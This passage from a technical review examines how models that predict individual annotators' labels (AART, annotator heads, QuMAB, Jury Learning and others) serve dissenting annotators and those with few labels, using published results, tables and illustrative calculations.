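- tweets from a study of racial bias in toxicity labels, with 334 annotators and 35 labels each.

They took the quarter of annotators who agreed with the majority least often and subtracted the model's accuracy for them from its accuracy for everyone else. Then they did the same for the quarter with the fewest labels. The table gives each gap, averaged over ten runs.

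| Minority quarter | Dataset | Majority labels | Annotator heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least like the majority | Offensive tweets | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Least like the majority | Irony | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Least like the majority | Racial bias | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fewest labels | Offensive tweets | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fewest labels | Irony | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fewest labels | Racial bias | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

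Heads and AART both narrowed the gap for dissenters, by a lot on two datasets and slightly on the irony dataset. Part of the majority-label model's gap exists because dissenters were chosen for the audit based on their disagreement with the majority.

For annotators with few labels, heads were clearly worst only on the offensive tweets. The paper concludes that AART is more equitable than both alternatives, but on that dataset the majority-label model had a smaller gap (0.03) than AART (0.06). The irony data could hardly have revealed a problem, because nearly all its annotators had labelled about the same number of items. On the racial-bias data, the gaps varied so much between runs that the difference between 0.03 and 0.07 may be noise.

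The audit reports the gaps between groups but not each group's accuracy. A gap can close because accuracy falls for the majority, as it did with the invented Model B earlier. There is reason to suspect this happened here, since Heads had a lower annotator-level F1 than the majority-label model on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Majority labels | Annotator heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
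| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Racial bias | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

A rough calculation separates the two explanations. If a quarter of annotators are dissenters, then

dissenters' accuracy = average accuracy − ¾ × gap

These estimates assume that average accuracy changed by as much as F1 did. On the offensive tweets, heads lowered the average by 4.9 points but narrowed the gap by 7 points, which raised dissenters by 5.3 points relative to the average. Dissenters would therefore have ended up about where they started, while everyone else would have lost nearly 7 points. By the same calculation, dissenters would have gained almost nothing from heads on irony but about 10 points on the racial-bias data. With AART, they would have gained about 8 points on the offensive tweets, 3 on irony and 14 on the racial-bias data.

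F1 and accuracy can change quite differently for people with few test labels, so these figures are only a guide. AART does appear to have helped the dissenting quarter, but the evidence for heads is strong on only one dataset.

If the classifier is linear, AART can't have produced those gains by learning that particular people object to particular content. The gains must then come from learning how strict each person is, or from a shared model that learned more from individual labels than from majority votes. Heads can learn a person's views about particular content, but their gaps for dissenters were almost identical to AART's. Either many dissenters in these datasets are just stricter or more lenient than others, or the heads had too few labels to learn anything more specific.

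Heads looked better on pooled F1, where they beat the majority-label model on every dataset and were slightly ahead of AART on irony (66.8 to 66.2). They evidently did well for prolific annotators, who dominate a pooled score.

### Vectors that can respond to the text

Some embedding models avoid the limits of a constant. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add the annotator vector before the encoder instead of after it. They also multiply it by a weight that depends on both the person and the text:

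weight = (W_s s_i) · (W_a f_j)

where s_i is the average of the word vectors in item i, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. The weighted vector then passes through every layer of the language model along with the words. Such a model could learn to raise the chance of "toxic" for Dev on jokes about foreigners and lower it on swearing.

The same paper introduces a second vector, the annotation embedding, built from a person's past labels. Each possible answer has a learned vector, and the model averages the vectors for the answers that the person gave. If p_jc is the share of annotator j's labels that were answer c, and v_c is the vector for that answer, then at test time

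annotation embedding = Σ_c p_jc v_c

The annotation embedding depends only on how often someone used each answer, not on which texts they applied it to. Ana, Ben and Carla each called half of their comments toxic, so they would all have the same annotation embedding, and Dev's would be close to theirs.

Comparing the two vectors gives a rough idea of how much the model learns beyond such habits. Deng and colleagues tested both on datasets with many annotators, scoring predictions against individual labels. These are the accuracies for BERT's base version:

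| Task | Labels per annotator | Person's most common answer | Text only | Text and annotation embedding | Text and annotator vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Emotion | 2,361 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Which text is funnier | 133 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Language inference | 24 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment | 41 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 |

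The most striking gain is on sentiment, where the annotation embedding raises accuracy by nearly 16 points. On this task, though, always guessing a person's most common answer already beats a model that reads the text. People evidently use the five-point scale very differently, so a model can gain a lot by learning their habits.

The annotator vector does better than the annotation embedding on emotion and humour, but only by about 1.5 points. That difference might reflect personal reactions to content, or just a better record of annotators' habits. On the offensive tweets and sentiment, the annotator vector does worse, even though it can learn more.

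In one of their examples, four people used a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive) to rate a sentence about discrimination against older readers. Their ratings were −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four, while the model with both vectors predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2, matching three of them. The second model's predictions vary between annotators, unlike the near-identical predictions that Heinisch and colleagues found in their recommender-style model, but differences in how people use the scale could account for this variation.

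Adding an annotator vector can also lower accuracy. It did so for all six language models, by 1.5 to 14 points, on a set of tweets with pejorative words labelled by three annotators. A shortage of labels can't explain most of that loss, because two of the annotators labelled the whole dataset and the third labelled only six tweets.

When Deng and colleagues tested the model on people absent from its training data, accuracy on sentiment was 43.9 with the text alone, 40.8 with the annotator embedding added, and 37.0 with the annotation embedding added. On the other four tasks, the embeddings changed accuracy by less than two points. Their training objective has no term that shrinks an untrained embedding toward zero, so the model doesn't automatically give a new annotator the average prediction, as it would with shrinkage.

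All the scores in their comparison pool the annotators, so we can't tell whether those who gained were dissenters or people whose habits differed slightly from the average but were easy to learn.

### Borrowing from other annotators

Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *QuMAB*, rely more openly on sharing information between annotators. Their model predicts how people judge images and videos. It learns a vector for each annotator, called a query, and compares it with different parts of an image to find what that person pays attention to. Before that step, a self-attention layer updates each query using all the others. They say this keeps annotators with few labels from "drifting too far from the group".

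Deleting 40% of the labels at random reduced QuMAB's accuracy by 20.4% on average, compared with 27.4% for the best of three older models. Removing the self-attention layer, with all labels present, lowered accuracy by between 5 and 12 points on each of the six tasks. Patterns shared across annotators therefore appear to account for much of the model's performance.

Whether sharing helps a dissenter depends on whether any similar annotators dissent too. Suppose the deleted labels include all of Dev's verdicts on jokes about foreigners. The model can fill the gap using annotators who resemble Dev on his other comments. If some of them object to the same jokes, their labels help the model predict his objections. If he is the only one who objects, his nearest neighbours are people who find the jokes harmless, and the model wrongly predicts that he does too.

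QuMAB's results suggest that sharing across annotators doesn't have to raise average accuracy at the expense of the worst-served person. On all six tasks, the lowest accuracy for any annotator was higher with QuMAB than with any of the older models. When people judged how safe a street looked, for instance, the lowest accuracy was 38% with QuMAB and no more than 27% with the others.

These people were not necessarily dissenters, and none had given few labels by the usual standard. The street images had 10 annotators with 4,300 labels each. The videos had 13 annotators, who gave between 970 and 5,202 labels each, so even the least active kept several hundred after the deletions. By comparison, annotators of the offensive tweets gave 60 labels each on average. The published results for deleted labels are averages over annotators, so a dissenter could have lost much more than 20% without noticeably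 changing the average.

### Checking whether predictions converge

If sharing pulls people together, the model should predict more agreement between them than there really is. A follow-up by several of the same researchers comes close to testing this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators, once from their real labels and once from the model's predictions. If M is the table of real agreement and M′ the table of predicted agreement, their measure is

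DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of zero means that the model reproduces exactly who agrees with whom. For comparison, they also calculated the score when every annotator simply gets the majority label, which makes everyone seem to agree completely.

| Task | Majority label for everyone | D-LEMA (an older model) | QuMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
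| Street images: happiness | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Street images: healthiness | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Street images: safety | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Street images: liveliness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Street images: orderliness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in videos | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

QuMAB preserves the pattern of agreement better than the majority label does on every task, so its sharing doesn't reduce all annotators to one opinion, though it comes fairly close on orderliness. D-LEMA, which trains a model for each annotator and then combines them, does no better than the majority label on three of the six tasks.

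DIC can't directly measure the pull toward the average because it squares each error, so a model that predicts too much agreement can get the same score as one that predicts too little. The average of M′ − M would distinguish the two, and averaging over one annotator's row would show whether the model makes that person look more conventional than they are. With ten annotators, a lone dissenter is in only nine of the 45 pairs, so the overall score could be good even if the model fits that person poorly.

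Research published in 2026 doesn't settle the question for embeddings. Muhumuza and colleagues tested soft labels and heads on contested posts, but not annotator embeddings. Lowmanstone and colleagues found across 46 datasets that dissent is associated with worse predictions, while sparsity is not. They included two methods from recommender systems that also learn a vector for each annotator, neural collaborative filtering and matrix factorisation, but did not include AART. The audit by Mokhberian and colleagues remains the most direct test of an annotator-embedding model on dissenting annotators.

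## Disagreement or scarce labels as the cause of poor fit

AART's audit examined dissenting annotators and annotators with few labels separately, so it could not show which condition causes the poor fit when one person has both. Lowmanstone and colleagues included both disagreement and label scarcity in a single regression, and their result suggests that scarcity matters little on average. Scarcity could still worsen the fit for dissenters in particular, and some dissenters may label too inconsistently for any model to predict.

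### A regression over 46 datasets

The 46 English datasets come from 16 sources and cover toxicity, politeness, humour, emotion and moral judgement. Their answer formats range from yes or no to a scale of 0 to 200. Lowmanstone and colleagues randomly cut the larger datasets to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators. They tested on 5% of the labels and kept at least one label for every text and every annotator in training.

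Their 15 algorithms belong to six families.

| Family | Versions | How it predicts a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 3 | Uses the mean of the text's ratings, of the annotator's ratings, or of all ratings |
| Annotator heads | 5 | Adds an output layer for each annotator to a shared text encoder |
| MASDA | 2 | Puts a small network for each annotator between a shared encoder and a shared output layer |
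| Kernel matrix factorisation | 1 | Learns a vector for each annotator and each text |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 1 | Learns similar vectors and combines them with a neural network |
| TabFM | 3 | Fills in missing ratings from the other ratings, using a model pretrained on tables |

For algorithm m, dataset d and annotator j, the regression is

error_mdj = α_md + β_D D_dj + β_S S_dj + γ T_dj + ε_mdj

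The error is the mean squared error divided by the squared rating range. D is the disagreement score, S is sparsity, and T is the logarithm of one plus the number of test labels. All three are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The term α_md accounts for each algorithm's overall performance on each dataset, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset under the same algorithm. The regression weights each annotator by their number of test labels and gives each family of algorithms equal weight, so the five versions of annotator heads don't outweigh the single version of matrix factorisation.

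Error increased by 0.025 per standard deviation of disagreement (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) and by 0.001 per standard deviation of sparsity (−0.001 to 0.003). If a model gives definite answers to a yes-or-no question, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred. On a scale from 0 to 4, it adds 0.4 to the mean squared error, which would turn a typical error of 1 point into about 1.2 points.

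The regression detects no effect of sparsity, and the top of the sparsity interval is less than a fifth of the bottom of the disagreement interval. The data therefore rule out an average effect of sparsity close in size to that of disagreement, at least in the form that the regression tests.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also resampled the 16 sources 10,000 times. This check matters because some sources supply ten datasets with the same annotators, and the main analysis treats those annotators as different people in each dataset. The disagreement effect remained, and the interval for sparsity again included zero. Leaving out each family of algorithms in turn didn't change either result significantly.

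### Why the sparsity result is weaker than it looks

The sparsity score changes as much with a person's thousandth label as with their tenth, although a model should learn much more from the tenth. A logarithm would reflect that better, and the regression does contain one, in T. T may absorb part of the effect of scarcity, because people who give more labels tend to have more of them in the test set. The published results do not report T's coefficient, γ.

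Many of the datasets also offer little contrast between annotators with few labels and those with many. In eight, everyone labelled every text, so the number of labels per annotator varies only through the random split. In another 20, annotators average fewer than five labels each, and in half of those the average is only 1.7. Only the remaining 18 datasets, which contain roughly four-fifths of the test labels, can show the effect of scarce labels.

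The annotators with the fewest labels are missing from the test set altogether. Eli's single label would have to go into training, which leaves none for testing. Someone with 20 labels can expect about one test label, and would then count a hundredth as much as someone with 100 test labels.

The regression also has no interaction term, so it treats scarcity as equally harmful to everyone. But shrinkage pulls predictions toward the average, which should mainly hurt annotators who are far from it. In the invented pool below, a tenth of annotators are dissenters, and half of the dissenters and half of the other annotators have few labels.

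| | Error with many labels | Error with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conformists (90%) | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Dissenters (10%) | 0.123 | 0.163 |

In this example, scarcity raises the dissenters' error by a third and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Yet the regression, which weights everyone equally, would give coefficients of 0.025 for disagreement and 0.002 for sparsity, both well within the published intervals. Adding the product of D and S to the regression would show this difference, with a coefficient of 0.006. The same data could be used for this test, although the estimate could be imprecise because the sparsest dissenters provided so few labels.

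Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. People who label a lot may differ from those who stop early, for instance in how carefully they read, and these differences could hide an effect of scarcity or create a false one. The authors suggest that people who withhold their ratings for privacy are unlikely to get much worse predictions. In the invented pool, this would be true for everyone except the dissenters, who make up a tenth of it.

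They also suggest that dataset makers who want high model performance write guidelines that increase agreement. This could well raise scores, but if annotators agree more because the guidelines tell them to set their own views aside, the model won't represent those views any better.

### Whether per-annotator models narrow the gap

A model that doesn't use the annotator's identity will predict people worse the more they disagree with others, so a positive disagreement slope does not by itself show that per-annotator models fail dissenters. The useful comparison is between the slope for a simple average and the slope for models that use the annotator's identity, but the main result pools both kinds of model. The appendices compare the model families' overall accuracy but don't give a disagreement slope for each one. Most families are more accurate than the averages, although the mean rating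 of a text beats every other algorithm on some datasets.

The leave-one-out check says less about this than it seems to. Every algorithm predicts the same test labels and every family has equal weight, so the pooled slope is the plain average of the six family slopes. It follows that

slope for one family = 6 × (pooled slope) − 5 × (slope without that family)

If the averages had a slope of 0.040 and the other five families 0.022, the pooled slope would be 0.025. Leaving out the averages would move it only to 0.022, well within the margin of error, even though the other models would have nearly halved the penalty for dissent. The check does show that the averages alone don't produce the result, but it doesn't measure how much the other families reduce the penalty. That could be calculated from the six re-fitted slopes with the formula above.

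### How repeated labels set a ceiling

If many high-disagreement annotators are careless, part of the slope reflects a limit on how well anyone can predict their labels rather than a failure to represent a minority view. The words that annotators highlighted in HateXplain make careless reading a less likely explanation for most of the disagreements in that dataset, but they don't show whether annotators would give the same label again.

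Asking annotators to label the same comments again directly measures how much of their deviation from the majority is consistent disagreement rather than random error. Suppose everyone else labels a set of comments "fine", but one annotator objects to a particular fifth of them, and another means to agree but presses the wrong button on a random fifth. If asked again, the first would probably object to mostly the same comments, while the second's errors would mostly fall on different ones.

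| Annotator | Disagreement score | Agreement with own earlier labels | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to a particular fifth | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| Errs on a random fifth | 0.20 | 68% | 80% |

The disagreement score can't tell them apart, but the repeated labels can. In general, suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability u, independently each time. A model can be right at most a share u of the time, and the chance of getting the same answer twice is

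s = u² + (1 − u)²

If u is the same for every comment, solving for it gives the ceiling:

best possible accuracy = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

If some comments are easy and others are toss-ups, the ceiling is lower, but it never falls below s.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers who were also fluent in English to judge 96 texts for hatefulness twice, at least two weeks apart. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated their own label 74.5% of the time. By the formula, even a perfect model would match between 74.5% and 85% of their labels. This limit varies a great deal between datasets. The Arabic speakers who labelled MuDAS repeated their own label 93.4% of the time, so a perfect model would match 93–97% of their labels.

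The majority vote was more consistent than the individual annotators, giving 88.4% of the texts the same label both times. Majority labels are therefore easier for a model to match than individual labels, regardless of whose views the model represents.

Individual annotators' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Switching randomly between two answers can't bring expected self-agreement below 50%, so the annotator at 20% must have changed how they used the labels, even though they passed the attention checks. The ceiling formula doesn't apply to annotators who change their use of the labels in this way.

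For squared error, the equivalent limit is a floor:

lowest possible error = half the average squared difference between first and second ratings

The hate-speech annotators changed their answer 25.5% of the time, which gives a floor on error of about 0.13. If self-agreement falls by ten percentage points, the floor rises by 0.05, as much as the increase in error that Lowmanstone and colleagues associate with two standard deviations of disagreement. If dissenters were even moderately less consistent than other annotators, their inconsistency could explain all of the increase in error with disagreement.

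Nobody knows whether dissenters label less consistently than conformists, at least in those 46 datasets. Lowmanstone and colleagues assume that the original labels reflect what annotators thought. When an annotator had given conflicting labels to duplicate texts, the researchers kept one label at random, which discarded some direct evidence of inconsistency. Counting those conflicts for dissenters and conformists would be an easy first test.

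### Evidence on whether dissent is stable

*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes measuring both whether annotators agree with each other and whether they repeat their own answers. If they disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or the labelling poor. In a trial of this approach, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and repeated the work after two weeks. The original annotators had disagreed on these items.

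On offensive language, workers agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time. 18% of the items showed the pattern expected from firm differences of opinion, and 30% showed the pattern expected from ambiguity. But when two experts judged which items were subjective and which were ambiguous, their judgments didn't match these patterns, and on some tasks the experts barely agreed with each other. Using the patterns to separate differences of opinion from ambiguity is sensible, but this experiment didn't validate it.

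All 16 workers were about equally consistent, but consistency varied widely in the hate-speech study, which suggests that the first result does not hold generally. Inconsistency could therefore help explain why models predict some people worse than others. Neither study reports whether the people who disagreed most with others were also the least consistent, which is needed to test that explanation.

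Annotators seem to be least consistent on the items they disagree about. Across the hate-speech texts, agreement between annotators correlated at 0.62 with annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports something similar for ratings of how subjective a text is. When two annotators scored 250 texts again, they changed their scores most where they had first disagreed most. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own old scores (0.58 and 0.42). Some of the original dissent evidently did not reflect a settled view. However, part of the change is due to chance, since unusually large disagreements tend to shrink when texts are scored again.

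How well a model appears to fit an annotator also depends on how fine the label scale is. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the reference annotator relabelled 232 images after about three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Among images that received a visibility class both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a good-or-poor divide. A model could therefore appear to fit this person's exact labels very poorly but the coarser ones well.

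Not all changes in an annotator's labels are noise. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then repeat the task months later. The expert assigned mostly the same functions in the same order, but shifted by one step. One reader is a very small sample, but a change this regular violates the ceiling's assumption that errors are independent.

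### Removing noise without removing dissent

Researchers rarely have repeated labels. *Consistency is Key* found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported them. Some researchers therefore try to identify careless labels from a single round of labeling.

Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, adapted a method that relies on the order in which neural networks learn. Networks tend to pick up general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be a mistake. The method turns each loss into a weight w, the estimated chance that the label is wrong, and trains each annotator head on a blend:

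loss = (1 − w) × (loss against the annotator's label) + ψ w × (loss against the model's own guess)

The setting ψ controls how strongly the model's guess counts. Suppose Dev labels a joke toxic, the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.1, and w is 0.8. If ψ is 1, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 28% chance of "toxic". If ψ is 0.5, that figure is 40%. Both are below 50%, so the correction has changed Dev's label to "fine".

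Jinadu and Ding report that high losses are associated with minority opinions as well as mistakes, but argue that a moderate ψ can remove noise and keep diversity. On the Gab Hate Corpus, accuracy against annotators' own labels was 59.5% with ψ at 0.25, 63.8% at 0.5 and 58.7% at 1. They don't give this accuracy for heads without correction, so the results don't show that correction improves predictions for individual annotators. On the emotion data, accuracy was about 50% at every setting, no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

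Their test with artificial noise doesn't settle the question either, because they flipped all the annotators' labels on a chosen item together, whereas a careless annotator makes mistakes that others don't share.

*NUTMEG* infers a correct label for each group. It assumes that annotators either give their group's label or answer carelessly, with a probability of carelessness that varies by person. If several members of a group depart from the majority in the same way, the method treats this as the group's view. On simulated data, its estimates of how careful people were correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct label for everyone.

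The assumption disadvantages an annotator who is alone in disagreeing with their group. Dev belongs to the largest age group, so if annotators were grouped by age, *NUTMEG* would treat his objections to jokes about foreigners as carelessness. Small groups also need many labels per item. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15.

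On real politeness ratings, models trained on the cleaned labels matched each group's distribution of answers better than models with a separate head for each annotator. On offensiveness ratings, cleaning made no significant difference. Noise in the raw individual labels therefore hurts prediction on at least one task, but the match to a group's distribution can improve while predictions for its dissenting members get worse.

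### Labels per annotator across seven corpora

Sarumi and colleagues' 2024 comparison of seven corpora comes closer to testing scarcity directly. The table gives macro-F1 on individual labels for the text-only and annotator-token models described earlier. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

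| Corpus | Labels per annotator | Alpha | Text only | With annotator token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 4,807 | 0.25 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 8.0 |
| Emotion | 2,576 | 0.27 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
| Brexit tweets | 1,120 | 0.35 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 9.0 |
| Offensive tweets | 66 | 0.36 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| Arabic tweets on sexism | 943 | 0.52 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 0.4 |
| Verdicts on social conduct | 47 | 0.58 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 5.2 |
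| Abuse of chatbots | 1,521 | 0.65 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |

Knowing the annotator helped by an average of 5.8 points in the four corpora where people agreed least (alpha below 0.4) and 2.7 points in the other three. This difference is expected, since a model gains little from telling people apart if they give the same answers. The gain shows no clear relationship to the number of labels per person across the full corpora, which also differ in subject, size and language.

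To isolate the effect of the number of labels per annotator, Sarumi and colleagues trained models on about 3,000 smaller datasets cut from these seven corpora. With the number of annotators fixed, the improvement over the text-only model had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of labels per annotator. On most corpora, the improvement levelled off after a couple of hundred labels. In earlier trials that varied the number of annotators, the number of labels mattered most in pools of 18 people or fewer (a correlation of 0.42), and nothing they measured correlated significantly with the improvement in larger pools.

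These findings are compatible with the null result for sparsity. Here all annotators lost labels together, so the shared parts of the model also had less data. In the regression, an annotator with few labels still benefits from what the model learned from everyone else. The levelling off also supports the suspicion that a linear measure of sparsity fits poorly.

Sarumi and colleagues recommend choosing a method by the level of agreement. Above an alpha of 0.5, they favour starting from a summary of the texts that each person labelled positive and negative. Combining this summary with the token did best on all three high-agreement corpora, but on two of them it beat the token alone by only 0.1 and 0.4 points. The clear gain, 1.9 points, came on the verdicts about social conduct, where people had the fewest labels, so scarce labels could explain it just as well as high agreement.

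None of these trials scored dissenters separately. The deletion test on QuMAB, described earlier, has the same gap.

### Removing labels from dissenters and conformists

An experiment could settle much of this by removing labels from randomly chosen annotators. Researchers would start with people who have given many labels and set aside a large test set for each. Before cutting any of the remaining labels, they would use them to identify dissenters and conformists. They would then pick a few people at random from each group, cut their training labels to 10, 30, 100 or 300, and retrain the model. They would keep everyone else's labels so that the shared parts of the model changed as little as possible.

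If E(n) is a group's average error with n training labels per person, the quantity of interest is

extra harm to dissenters = [E(n) − E(all)] for dissenters − [E(n) − E(all)] for conformists

Because the annotators left with few labels are chosen at random, differences in care or motivation can't explain the result. The researchers would need several random draws, since the ten remaining labels might miss the comments on which someone dissents. With a second round of labels from the same people, they could also estimate each person's floor. The explanations for poor fit then predict different results for dissenters.

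| Explanation | Error with all labels | Effect of removing labels | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are too scarce | Near the floor | Error rises more than for conformists | High |
| The model can't express the view | Well above the floor | Error changes little | High |
| The annotator is inconsistent | High, but near a high floor | Error changes little | Low |

Running the experiment on several kinds of model would make it more informative. If AART's shared layer is linear, Dev should fall in the second row, because a constant can't represent his objections however many labels he gives. With a model where his vector interacts with the text, he might move to the first row.

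The emotion corpus has 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, enough for a modest version. The most dissenting quarter would be 13 people. With 300 test labels each and an accuracy of about 75%, the limited number of test labels would give the group a standard error of roughly 0.7 percentage points, and differences between people would add to it. Researchers could do the removal part with the existing labels, but they would need to ask people to label some of the same texts again to tell an inconsistent dissenter from one whom the model can't represent.

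## Group membership as a substitute for missing labels

Crowd workers often finish a task and leave, so researchers can't always collect more labels from someone who gave only a few. If the dataset records people's age, gender or politics, a model can also use labels from annotators who share those traits. This helps when the person's views are typical of their group, but it can misrepresent them otherwise. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such traits in practice.

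### Pulling an annotator toward a group

The shrinkage estimate described earlier mixes an annotator's own labels with the average of the whole population. Group borrowing replaces the population average with the average of the annotator's group. Suppose annotators as a whole call 30% of comments toxic, while those over sixty call 55% toxic. The table gives the expected estimates for three older annotators with five labels each. As before, each annotator's own labels count for a fifth of the estimate.

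| Older annotator | True rate | Pulled toward everyone | Pulled toward older annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the group | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Agrees with the majority, like Carla | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Much stricter than the group | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The group average greatly improves the estimate for the typical member and somewhat improves it for the strictest one. For someone like Carla, it replaces a correct estimate with one that is 20 points too high. The dividing line is halfway between the two averages, at 42.5%. If true rates within the group follow a bell curve, then

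share of members whom the group average fits worse = Φ(−|m_g − m| / 2σ_g)

where m_g is the group's average, m is everyone's, σ_g is the standard deviation within the group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the group average fits about 20% of older annotators worse. If older annotators called only 35% of comments toxic on average, it would fit 43% of them worse, and most of the others would gain little.

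The choice of average matters mainly for people with few labels. With 180 labels, the two estimates would differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

Dev gains nothing from this method because he belongs to the largest age group, whose average is close to the overall average. Group borrowing can help minority-group annotators who think like their group, but it doesn't particularly help dissenting annotators. Xu and Jurgens warn that pulling estimates toward demographic groups can also understate the differences within each group and make the boundaries between groups seem more real than they are.

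### How jury learning predicts each juror

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that borrows in this way. The person running a content filter chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment.

The model combines a vector for the text with vectors for the annotator's groups and a vector for the individual annotator. The group vectors are trained on every member's labels, which helps when an individual gave few labels. The individual vector captures how the annotator differs from their groups. Later layers model interactions between all these vectors, so an annotator's effect on the prediction can depend on what the text is about. That isn't possible in AART if its output layer is linear.

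To reach a verdict, the system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. As Gordon and colleagues note, this protects the verdict from errors about a few jurors but not from errors that affect most of them. If the model predicted ratings too close to the majority's for all the jurors from a small group, the verdict would be skewed in the same direction.

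The researchers tested the model on the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, where most people rated about 20 comments on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. A baseline that ignored the annotator had an error of 0.90. Adding group traits reduced it to 0.81, and adding annotator identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Identities accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement, and might have accounted for more if they had been added first.

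Gordon and colleagues also scored individual predictions by group, which few papers on per-annotator models do.

| Annotators | Number in test set | Baseline error | Jury learning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The gap in prediction error between Black and White annotators shrank from 0.25 to 0.05, and errors fell for both. This is good evidence that a per-annotator model can serve a minority group much better than a single prediction does. It's weaker evidence that group membership can substitute for missing labels, because the comparison by race uses the full model, which takes each annotator's identity as input as well as their traits. The averages also don't show how well the model predicted people who disagreed with their own group.

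In a separate study, 16 content moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform. They gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times the share of seats that non-binary people had in the training data. Such a jury gives a small group real influence, but its verdicts depend heavily on how well the model predicts the labels of a few people.

### Demographics, surveys and the people a comment targets

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same toxicity data to predict whether a comment offends the people it is about. Those people may be a small fraction of the annotators, so a majority vote can easily hide their objections.

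The system has two parts. The first part, a version of the text encoder RoBERTa, reads the comment together with a short description of an annotator and predicts that person's rating. The description can include demographic traits, such as age, race and politics, and survey answers about the annotator's experience of toxic content and whether they consider it a problem. The second part, a version of the early text-generating model GPT-2, writes out which groups the comment targets. The system then finds annotators whose descriptions mention those groups and predicts their ratings.

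On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the second part identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least a partial match for 81%. When it picks the wrong groups, the system relies on predicted ratings for the wrong people, however accurate those predictions are.

The table gives the error for individual ratings with different information about the annotator.

| Information added to the text | Error |
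|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and identifier | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Using either demographics or survey answers reduced the error by 10%, and using both reduced it by 22%. Adding annotator identifiers made predictions worse in every comparison, whereas Gordon and colleagues found the opposite on the same data.

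Adding demographics and survey answers reduced the error for people targeted by a comment from 0.89 to 0.73. This was a large improvement, though slightly smaller than the one for annotators in general. The system also got better at predicting how much members of the targeted group would disagree with each other. Fleisig and colleagues value this because it helps avoid treating the group as having one opinion, but a system can predict the amount of disagreement without identifying who dissents.

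Small groups did not always have the largest errors. The error was 0.63 for non-binary annotators and 1.24 for liberals, one of the largest groups in the data.

The result for identifiers is less clear than it looks. Because the data contained no annotator identifiers, Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. More than 91% of these sets belonged to a single annotator, so a description with both kinds of answers was almost an identifier itself, in words that a language model handles better than an arbitrary number. With about 18 of a typical annotator's 20 labels in the training data, the model could have learned individual habits from the descriptions.

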